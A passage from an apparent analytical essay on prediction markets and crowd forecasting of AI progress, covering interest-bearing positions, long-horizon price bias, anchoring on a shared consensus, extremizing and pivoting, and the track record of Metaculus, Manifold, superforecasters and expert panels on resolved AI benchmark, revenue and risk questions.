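| 10 years | 4% | 3.5% interest on the position | 28.0%–34.6% | 6.5 |
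| 10 years | 4% | daily loans of 1% of the money still tied up | 29.5%–31.1% | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 10% | 3.5% interest on the position | 13.7%–67.9% | 54.2 |

Interest at close to the market rate removes most of the problem for people who would otherwise keep their money in a savings account. It helps much less for people who would otherwise own shares, as the last row shows, and anyone who follows AI closely enough to forecast it may expect returns even higher than 10% from shares in AI companies.

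Polymarket's traders mostly don't get this help on AI questions. In March 2026, Polymarket paid 4% a year on positions in 13 listed groups of markets, none of them about AI. The groups covered elections, the survival of national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine.

Manifold has tried both methods. Its daily loans return 1% of the money still tied up each day, and traders repay them when the market resolves. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that these loans do little. In its example, a trader who discounts the future by 1% a day makes a fair 100-mana bet that lasts a week. The bet loses 6.8 mana in value without loans, 6.6 with them, and 0.07 if the position pays 1% interest a day. But the example covers only a week, when the loans return less than 7% of the stake. Over a year they return about 97%, so on a ten-year bet unlimited loans would work better than Kalshi's interest.

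Under Manifold's January 2026 rules, a user's total loans can't exceed their net worth, and loans on any one market can't exceed 5% of it. A trader near the limit reported raising the smallest edge they would bet on from 1.8% to 4% while free loans were paused. Another complained that a cap on total loans without interest "just pushes people to invest in short term markets". Manifold had briefly paid 5% interest on positions but stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

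All this assumes that the trader holds the contract to the end. A trader who expects the price to reach 30% within a year can sell then, and needs compensation for only one year. That makes the band much narrower when news is likely to persuade other traders. But the trader then depends on others to correct the price, and they have the same reason to stay out.

Metaculus and bets between friends who pay each other afterwards have no such band, because neither ties up money. People who expect transformative AI may have another reason to avoid long contracts, since money might be worth less to them once that AI arrives.

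### Do long-dated prices lean towards 50%?

The no-trade band allows errors in both directions, but there are reasons to expect more errors toward 50%. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts* (Page and Clemen, 2013) starts from the same two inequalities and adds traders with different beliefs. At a price of 80 cents, a buyer of Yes ties up four times as much money as a buyer of No. For most plausible spreads of beliefs, when the payoff is further away, more potential Yes buyers than No buyers drop out, and the price falls. Below 50%, the same process pushes the price up.

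They tested this on 1,787 markets from the exchange Intrade, with more than 500,000 transactions. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before a market ended, as the model predicts. Prices very close to 0 or 100% were about right, which the model doesn't explain.

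Contracts bought at 80 cents that succeed 87.4% of the time return about 9%, but once Page and Clemen allowed for the time value of money, only traders with a fairly low discount rate could have earned an excess return. So the prices were inaccurate, but correcting them was not very profitable. Readers could still learn from the prices, and those who knew about the bias and adjusted 80% to 87% would have forecast better than the market. It is much less clear how to adjust the price of a ten-year AI contract, since the longest market in the data ran for only 649 days.

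*Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) reached a similar result by comparing the returns from buying Yes and buying No. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets* (Maresca, 2026) summarises the argument. A trader who thinks an event has a 20% chance expects to earn 11% by buying Yes at 18 cents, but less than 3% by buying No when Yes costs 22 cents. Low prices drift upwards because the first trade is much more likely to meet the return a trader requires.

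Maresca then simulated markets with ten AI traders each, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The true probability was 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws from it, enough for a good estimate. Traders could also invest in a safe asset at 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. Over 400 runs, Maresca varied whether the market lasted four days or two years and whether positions paid interest. The longer horizon added only 0.72 percentage points to the average pricing error, compared with about 6 predicted by an extended version of Antweiler's model. Interest removed about 83% of that increase. In the two-year markets, it also raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets.

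The small pricing error is encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI questions. These traders all had nearly the same, good information and were trying to maximise wealth. There were no noise traders to push the price away from the truth, so there was little test of whether other traders would correct it. The fall in participation seems more relevant. It will take years to check the effect of interest on real markets, because Kalshi introduced it only in October 2024.

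Long-dated prices can also be biased and still beat the alternatives. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared polls with prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, for the US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, and it also beat the polls more than 100 days before the vote. AGI has no equivalent of a voter poll, so the alternatives to a biased price may be even weaker.

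### How much money and attention AI questions get

Over the 30 days to 18 November 2026, traders paid $25.4 billion for contracts with a face value of $114.8 billion across all of Kalshi's markets, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* (2026). Open interest, the value of contracts still outstanding, was $1.3 billion. Traders therefore paid almost 20 times the open interest in a month, which suggests that most positions last for hours or days. The no-trade band would lead us to expect this, but the popularity of short events must also explain much of it.

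AI questions are probably a tiny part of this. People bet nearly $10 million on one OpenAI model release, which is a big market for an AI question but only about 0.04% of what Kalshi's traders paid that month. Alexander notes that prediction markets cover few questions of general interest. They have been slow to offer conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a given party won, partly because these attract fewer customers than sports betting.

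On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast the date of the first general AI system, a large number for an unpaid question. That count doesn't measure how many have researched the question or revisited their forecast recently. The reward for doing so is a fraction of a point, which they may receive in the 2030s.

### Disputed outcomes

A trader can predict an event correctly and still lose money if the contract resolves incorrectly. If the event has probability *q* and the contract resolves incorrectly with probability *e*, whichever answer is true, Yes pays out with probability *q* + *e*(1 − 2*q*). With *q* = 97% and *e* = 3%, that is 94.2%. Someone who buys Yes at 94 cents expecting to make 3 cents will make about a fifth of a cent on average, which is less than Kalshi's fee of 0.4 cents. Even a small risk of incorrect resolution can therefore stop traders from pushing the price of a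 nearly certain event closer to 100 cents. A dispute over the outcome also delays the payout, which widens the range of prices at which trading isn't worthwhile.

Platforms have handled this risk differently. Manifold said in an early FAQ that nothing would happen if a market's creator resolved it wrongly, and advised users to avoid creators they didn't trust. The risk is probably greater for longer-term questions, because question writers can't foresee every system that might partly satisfy their criteria. A test for AGI that seems precise in 2026 may look ambiguous when an AI passes most of it, or passes it under conditions the question didn't mention.

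Alexander complains that markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". When a question's criteria can be gamed, a trader may earn more by studying their wording than by studying AI. The price can then move five points because a trader has read the rules more carefully, and readers who see only the price may mistake the move for news about AI.

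## How copying the consensus weakens a crowd forecast

A forecaster who copies a good consensus usually improves their own forecast but adds no new information to the consensus. If many people start from the same published number, their average can stay close to it even when each of them knows something new.

### Counting one number a hundred times

Suppose a published survey gives an estimate *y* of some quantity, such as the year an AI system will pass a certain test. Each of 100 forecasters sees *y* and has private evidence, *z*<sub>i</sub>. All these signals are right on average, and their errors are independent with variance 1. Each forecaster's best individual forecast is (*y* + *z*<sub>i</sub>)/2, which has an error variance of 0.5.

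The average of the 100 reports is (*y* + *z̄*)/2, where *z̄* is the average of the private signals. Its error variance is (1 + 0.01)/4 = 0.2525, compared with 0.01 for *z̄* alone. The private errors mostly cancel, but every forecast contains the same error from *y*. Adding 1,800 forecasters would only reduce the variance to 0.2501. However many forecasters share the same survey, their average is no more accurate than the average of two such forecasters who read different surveys.

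Each person gave *y* the right weight for their own forecast, but *y* then makes up half of the average. Somebody who could see all the evidence would give it a weight of 1/101.

A reader who knows the public number, *y*, can correct for the copying, because 2 × average − *y* equals *z̄*. If the survey's date is 2034 and the average forecast is 2032, the private evidence points to 2030. The new information in a consensus is its distance from the public number, so the reader should move further from that number than the consensus did. A reader who knew only *y* improves their log score by about 0.69 nats by adopting the average as it stands and by 2.30 nats by adopting the corrected figure.

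The correction assumes that forecasters give both signals equal weight. The table shows what happens when they don't.

| Weight on private evidence | One forecaster's error variance | Error variance of the average of 100 | After the correction 2 × average − *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.253 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.010 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.068 | 0.273 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.010 | 1.040 |

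An individual does best by giving the survey 50% weight, while the crowd does best when its members almost ignore it. If they ignored it completely, the correction would make the average about 100 times worse. Choosing better weights for the forecasters doesn't solve the problem either, because any weight on a forecast applies to its shared and private parts alike (*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, 2017).

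### Why it still makes sense to defer

Suppose a 101st forecaster has a private signal and sees the average of the first 100. Their best forecast gives that average about 80% of the weight and has an error variance of 0.20. If they had seen only the survey, their error variance would have been at least 0.5. Someone with no private evidence does best to copy the average. Deferring is therefore rational for anyone who wants the most accurate forecast for their own use, and on Metaculus it also tends to earn peer points.

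However, the newcomer's report contains only a fifth of their private information. When everybody does this in sequence, the early forecasters gain too much influence. If 100 people with independent signals and no survey arrive one at a time, and each reports the midpoint between their own signal and the average so far, the first person ends up with about 11% of the weight in the final average instead of 1%. The error variance is about 0.024 instead of 0.010, which is what an independent crowd less than half the size would produce.

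Copying does much less harm if people answer independently first. If 100 people make their own forecasts and then all move halfway to the average, the average doesn't change. Their forecasts end up closer together, though, which could mislead a reader who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### Cascades

In extreme cases, people rationally ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people deciding in turn whether to adopt something equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private signal that is correct with probability *p*, and can see what earlier people chose but not why.

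1. The first person follows their signal.
2. The second person can infer the first signal. If their own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and they choose at random.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third person should copy them even when their own signal disagrees.
4. The third person's choice then reveals nothing about their signal, so the fourth person faces the same situation and also copies, and so does everyone after that.

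When people choose one after another and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time. A majority vote among 100 such signals would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The crowd does worse because of cascades, in which people copy earlier choices regardless of their own signals. Even when the signals are barely better than a coin flip, a cascade has begun by the tenth person more than 99.9% of the time. Because everybody knows that the agreement rests on very few signals, a little new public information can reverse it.

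A complete cascade is unlikely on a forecasting platform, because a probability reveals more about a forecaster's evidence than a yes or no does. If the first forecaster says 70% and the second says 84%, a third can work out that both had favourable evidence. If everyone reasoned this way, the latest forecast would reflect everyone's evidence. In practice, members of Metaculus mostly look at a median, and they can't tell which forecasts behind it are based on new evidence and which are copies.

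Trading on an exchange is more like the choices in the model. A trader whose evidence is worth less than the fee doesn't trade, so nobody else learns of that evidence.

### What happened when a platform hid its consensus

The best field evidence comes from Estimize, a site where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings per share. For *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019), Da and Huang worked with the site in 2015 to hide its consensus and other users' forecasts from randomly selected users on randomly selected stocks. They matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see everything.

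The users who could see the other forecasts were individually more accurate by about a fifth of a cent per share. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth for 62 of 103 earnings releases. Coin flips would favour the blind group at least that much about one time in 40. In a pilot with 13 releases, the same users first made blind forecasts and could then revise them after seeing the others. The blind average was significantly better for ten releases, the revised average for two, and one was a tie.

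An identity that Da and Huang use explains how both results can hold:

squared error of the consensus = average squared error of the individuals − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the forecasts from the consensus. Seeing other people's forecasts reduced the individual errors slightly, but it reduced diversity by more. The forecasts of users who could see the others had about 11% less spread.

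In earlier data, Da and Huang found that early errors were more likely to remain in the final consensus when more users had looked at the existing forecasts. The users whose forecasts were viewed most had extra influence but were no more accurate. Estimize made all forecasts blind in November 2015, and its consensus became more accurate over the following year. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

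Estimize users who couldn't see the platform's consensus could still see the consensus of Wall Street analysts. So a platform can improve its crowd forecast by hiding its own consensus, even when it can't hide other public forecasts.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 people in which even mild social influence could harm a crowd's estimates. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that other studies found large benefits and argues that the result depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. For example, a crowd that starts with a few wild guesses may have more to gain from discussion than a crowd of analysts who have all read the same earnings report.

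### When contests push people away from the consensus

Some incentives discourage copying. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, analyse a contest in which each forecaster has one shared and one private signal, and the closest forecast wins a prize. Forecasts near the shared signal have many close rivals, so forecasters can improve their chances of winning by moving further towards their private signal. Everyone therefore exaggerates their private signal, and the average forecast is more accurate than it would have been if everyone had forecast honestly.

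In the earlier table, this is like raising the weight on private information from 50% to 75%. Each forecaster's error variance rises from 0.5 to 0.625, but the crowd's falls from 0.253 to 0.068. Overconfidence can have the same effect. Da and Huang found that Estimize users gave their private information more weight than they should have, and suggest this as one reason the Estimize consensus beat Wall Street's.

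But competition can also produce a less useful kind of exaggeration. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who want to beat a rival typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 100%, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose the public number is 90% and a forecaster's evidence has brought them down to 80%. Exaggerating the evidence means reporting 70%, which makes it easier to see, while exaggerating towards certainty means reporting perhaps 88%, which hides it. Metaculus tournaments use squared scores, which encourage some exaggeration towards certainty, and it isn't clear that their small prizes lead forecasters to exaggerate their evidence much.

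### Hiding, extremizing and pivoting

Metaculus's hidden period is also meant to keep the first predictions from biasing later ones, according to its FAQ. Members can also hide the community forecast in their settings. The Estimize results suggest that hiding the forecast should help, though the benefit of the hidden period probably shrinks on a question that stays open for years, since most of its forecasts come after the median is visible.

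Platforms and readers can also extremize a combined forecast, which means moving it away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor above 1. Suppose three forecasters start from 50% and each reaches 70% from separate evidence. Together, their evidence supports 93%, which corresponds to a factor of 3. If all three relied on the same evidence, 70% is already right and the factor should be 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) gives another reason to extremize averages, which is that random errors near the ends of the scale push an average towards 50%. That reason doesn't apply to a median, which is what Metaculus publishes.

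Extremizing, which moves an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%, generally improved the averages in the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. But according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), teams of superforecasters, who converge on similar forecasts, often needed very little or no extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that when experts share information, the best combined forecast can be less confident than the average of their forecasts.

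On Metaculus, moving the average forecast further from 50% seems to help only a little. Across 899 resolved Yes/No questions, the average log-odds (weighted towards recent forecasts) had a Brier score of 0.116. Multiplying the average by 1.55, roughly the best factor in hindsight, reduced the score to 0.111. A factor of about 1.73, derived from theory rather than from these questions, did equally well. Moving forecasts away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved Yes, instead of away from 50% reduced the score to 0.106, although nobody could have known that exact share in advance.

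The choice of starting point matters a lot for unlikely AI events. Suppose a well-known survey gives an event a 10% chance and the crowd's average is 20%. Extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 1.55 lowers the forecast to about 10%, which removes what the crowd added to the survey's estimate. Correcting for the shared survey number would instead raise it to about 30%. Extremizing away from 50% is therefore a poor remedy when everybody started from the same low number.

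Pivoting is meant to remove the effect of the shared number without knowing what that number was. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for their own estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's. People with private evidence expect others' estimates to be closer to the public number than their own, so the gap between the two averages shows which way the private evidence points. The "minimal pivot" is 2*f* − *g*, where *f* is the average estimate and *g* is the average guess.

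In the survey example, a forecaster's best guess at the others' average is ¾*y* + ¼*z*<sub>i</sub>. The minimal pivot equals ¼*y* + ¾*z̄*, which reduces the error variance from 0.253 to 0.068. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes a correction twice as strong, 3*f* − 2*g*, which recovers *z̄* exactly in this example. Rilling proves that, under the model's assumptions, this is the strongest correction of its type that never does worse on average than a large crowd's simple average, whatever the share of forecasters with private evidence or the quality of that evidence.

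Rilling tested the method on data from 12 experiments. It beat the simple average in all 12 and was the best of seven methods in eight of them. When people estimated the bias of coins after seeing some shared and some private flips, the typical error fell from 7.5 points to 5.3. The gains were much smaller for college basketball games, the only future events that people forecast. The typical error fell by about 3% in one set of games and by less than 1% in the other.

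Nobody can apply this method to Metaculus's published forecasts, because the site asks members only for their own probability. Metaculus would also have to ask the extra question while the median is still hidden, because once it is displayed, everybody knows roughly what the others think and the gap between *f* and *g* mostly disappears.

### Anchoring on AI questions

People who forecast AI probably share a lot of information. Many of them read the same surveys, scenarios and benchmark charts, and they can all look up the Metaculus median for AGI. The 1,900 people behind that median therefore likely provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent forecasters, but there is no good estimate of how many. Metaculus leaves bots out of the median by default, which helps if bots make similar errors.

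There is very little direct evidence that a prominent scenario or survey anchors AI forecasts. The experiments described here covered earnings, coins, calories, prices, trivia and basketball, but not AI. If the median forecast moves after a famous scenario comes out, forecasters may be copying it, but they may also have found its arguments convincing or reacted to the same model releases that prompted it.

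A platform could test for anchoring by repeating the Estimize experiment on an AI question. It would ask a random half of the newcomers for a forecast before showing them the median, and show the others the median first. If the second group's forecasts were much closer to the median, that would show anchoring within weeks, before the question resolves. To learn whether anchoring makes the consensus less accurate, the platform would need to run the test on AI questions that resolve soon.

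## Crowd accuracy on AI questions that have been settled

Thousands of questions about AI now have known answers, so we can check how accurate crowds were and whether they did better than a simple rule, such as assuming the latest trend will continue.

### The record up to 2023

A July 2021 review covered 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, using the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. On 41 yes/no questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, the crowd's probabilities implied about 17 Yes answers, and there were 11. On 16 numeric questions, progress was faster than the crowd expected on eight and slower on eight. Only two of the 16 answers fell inside the range to which the crowd gave a 50% chance, when about eight would be expected from a well-calibrated crowd. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from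 the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, describes the review as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did.

In 2023 Metaculus responded to a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance by analysing all the AI questions that had resolved on the site. The 64 yes/no questions drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The community's Brier score was 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. For the 88 numeric questions Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every yes/no question of the form "will the answer be at most *x*?" The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range.

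Metaculus also pointed out that a score of 0.207 can come from hard questions as well as from bad forecasts. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair response to the claim that the crowd was "near chance", but both baselines describe a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject. The community's lead over Laplace's rule on AI questions was about as small.

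The site also had the Metaculus Prediction, a forecast that gave more weight to people with good records and extremized the result. It did better than the community on yes/no questions (0.182) and worse on numeric ones (0.103). One analyst explained in the comments that the community's worst numeric forecasts were already too confident, and extremizing made them even more confident.

Prieto studied a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with cash prizes and horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed, on a scale where an even spread of probability scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. On 11 numeric questions from an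 earlier series, answered by a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, the average was 1.77.

The pooled tournament forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, but they combined errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but by no more than chance could explain.

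When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often far too optimistic. The true value fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th, though it should have fallen in the higher range four times as often as in the lower one. Prieto doubts that all of these misses concern AI progress. One group of questions was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Others asked for the number of new papers over six months, which may depend on conference deadlines.

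### Benchmarks

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a play-money prediction market that pays prizes to its best traders. On one question, forecasters expected the best AI to solve 12.7% of MATH, a set of competition math problems, by mid-2022. The result was 50.3%. In the comments on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), one participant blamed part of the crowd's overconfidence on Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a forecast could be. The participant still thought the MATH result would very likely have been above their 95th percentile without the limit.

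Some crowds did better in the next round. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) covers forecasts that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made in July 2022 for the following June. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the result on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, was at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly despite having an extra month.

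Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had argued publicly that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. The forecast therefore left out public information, which semi-strong efficiency would rule out. It also left out private information. A Hypermind participant commented that they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public and had stayed out of the MMLU question for that reason.

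The largest test of experts against generalists comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

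| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Some of the superforecasters' error came from overlooking news. Google's Minerva model raised the record on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50% around the time the tournament began. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' first forecasts for 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%. They raised these forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough.

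Experts surveyed in the same period also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In mid-2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. They expected AI to need years before it could write a high school history essay, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, but ChatGPT came out within months.

More recent forecasters did better. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were not typical members of the public. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and most of those with AI experience were fairly junior. The table uses results that the AI Digest published with the research organisation Epoch AI. The last two columns compare the median forecast's error with the error from assuming that the best score would not change.

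| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast's error | Error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing issues in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
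| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |

The forecast beat the no-change rule on all five benchmarks. It was too low on four, though the difference was tiny on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Epoch AI's reading of the forecasters' explanations for Cybench suggests that some of them didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

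The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. Most of its questions extend to 2030 or beyond, but some forecasts already look too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

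That miss looks worse than it was. A reader pointed out in the comments that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Still, the model needed only a few weeks of the five years the forecasters had to work with.

The same thing happened on a less noisy measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the starting figure on 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and experts expected a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes,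 close to a year-end forecast that would have looked bold to anyone who had seen only the starting figure.

LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or greatly help to solve, a Millennium Problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040 in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Bazir gives the panel's 2030 forecast as 20% in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. AI solved one in 2026. The panel's 20% gets a log score of −1.61, better than the −3.00 for the top forecasters' 5%. However, the top forecasters' question had a much shorter deadline, so the scores don't show that the panel knew more.

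### Revenue, risk and public concern

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey were much less accurate on revenue than on benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found little sign that forecasters had misread "annualized", which means the current rate of revenue multiplied up to a year. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the right measure and only two clearly used the wrong one.

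A better explanation is that the survey gave all respondents an outdated starting point. Its figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that every respondent shares. The outdated figure explains only part of the miss, though. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

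They overestimated public concern about technology, however. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. Some of the forecasters who gave much higher numbers had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract attention sooner.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. Forecasters gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. Many respondents had doubted that a model could help create truly new threats.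 Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but overlooked that a model could also meet the criteria by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

The Metaculus tournament's compute forecasts were too high, but some of the questions were about supercomputers that have little to do with AI. LEAP's questions about the capacity of large data centres and the share of working hours that use AI mostly run to 2030, so they can't yet show whether crowds overestimate or underestimate the pace of adoption. For now, the best measure of adoption with settled results is revenue, which the crowd underestimated.

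These forecasters don't seem to underestimate technological progress in general. In the 2022 tournament, the same groups greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, domain experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual total was 0.01 million. Adjusting every technology forecast upwards because of the AI results would therefore have made the climate forecasts worse.

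### Comparison with trend extrapolation

The no-change rule is easy to beat when a benchmark is improving quickly. Trend extrapolation is much harder to beat, and few studies have compared forecasters with it. The Forecasting Research Institute made that comparison across all 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, did not beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

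This is the most direct evidence on whether these crowds had additional information, and it is not encouraging. It has two limitations. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on those. The questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so the comparison doesn't show how the crowd would have compared with a trend on AI questions alone.

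The AI Digest results give a mixed picture. On Cybench, people who ignored the trend dragged the forecast down. On revenue, someone who started from the correct figure and tripled it would have been $11.2 billion too low, while the crowd was $14.4 billion too low. On SWE-Bench Verified, some people expected scores to rise quickly to about 90%, where they thought the benchmark would saturate, and the crowd overshot. (Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested could together solve 87% of the problems, so a higher score was possible.)

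Trends can also change abruptly. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25% within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024, a jump that a line through the earlier scores would have missed. Fitting a trend also requires choosing a starting point, how many years to include and whether there is a ceiling. AI Digest forecasters who mentioned past rates of improvement on RE-Bench reached different forecasts from them. A fair test would fix the rule for fitting the trend before anyone knows the answer. Until somebody runs that test on a large set of AI questions, it isn't clear whether crowds add anything to a well-chosen trend.

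### Manifold and the exchanges

Manifold's *Calibration* page reports an overall Brier score of 0.173, based on a sample of trades on resolved yes/no questions with at least 15 traders. The score covers all subjects and gives the most weight to heavily traded markets.

Measured calibration depends heavily on when a study samples the price. Suppose a market on a coin flip stands at 50% before the flip and moves to 100% or 0% when people see the result. If each price lasts for half of the market's life, the average price is 75% or 25%. Every market that averaged 75% resolves Yes, so the market looks badly underconfident even though its price was right at each moment. A commenter made this point in *look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city*, and another noted that Manifold looks almost perfectly calibrated if we use the price at the midpoint of each market.

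The most detailed figures for AI questions come from *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated*, which sorts the site's resolved yes/no markets by topic. The skill score in the table is the fraction by which the market's Brier score improved on that of always forecasting the topic's overall Yes rate. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the market did no better than that fixed forecast.

| Manifold topic | Markets | Resolved Yes | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at the midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
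|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| US politics, for comparison | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |

On AI questions, the fixed answer has a Brier score of 0.217, while the markets scored about 0.181 soon after opening and 0.149 at the midpoint. The traders therefore knew something, but most of the improvement came late, when news had made many answers fairly clear. Across all topics, new markets also overestimated the chance of Yes by about 8 percentage points, a bias that shrank to about 1 point near resolution. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* describes the same bias.

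These numbers need some caution because they rely on hindsight. The author left out markets that had fewer than three traders or lasted less than a week, which nobody could have known when the markets opened. After a reader objected to this, the author agreed and decided to withdraw the post. The snapshots have a similar problem, because nobody knows in advance that a market is three days from resolving. The Yes rate also comes from hindsight, but that makes it a stronger baseline than a real forecaster would have had.

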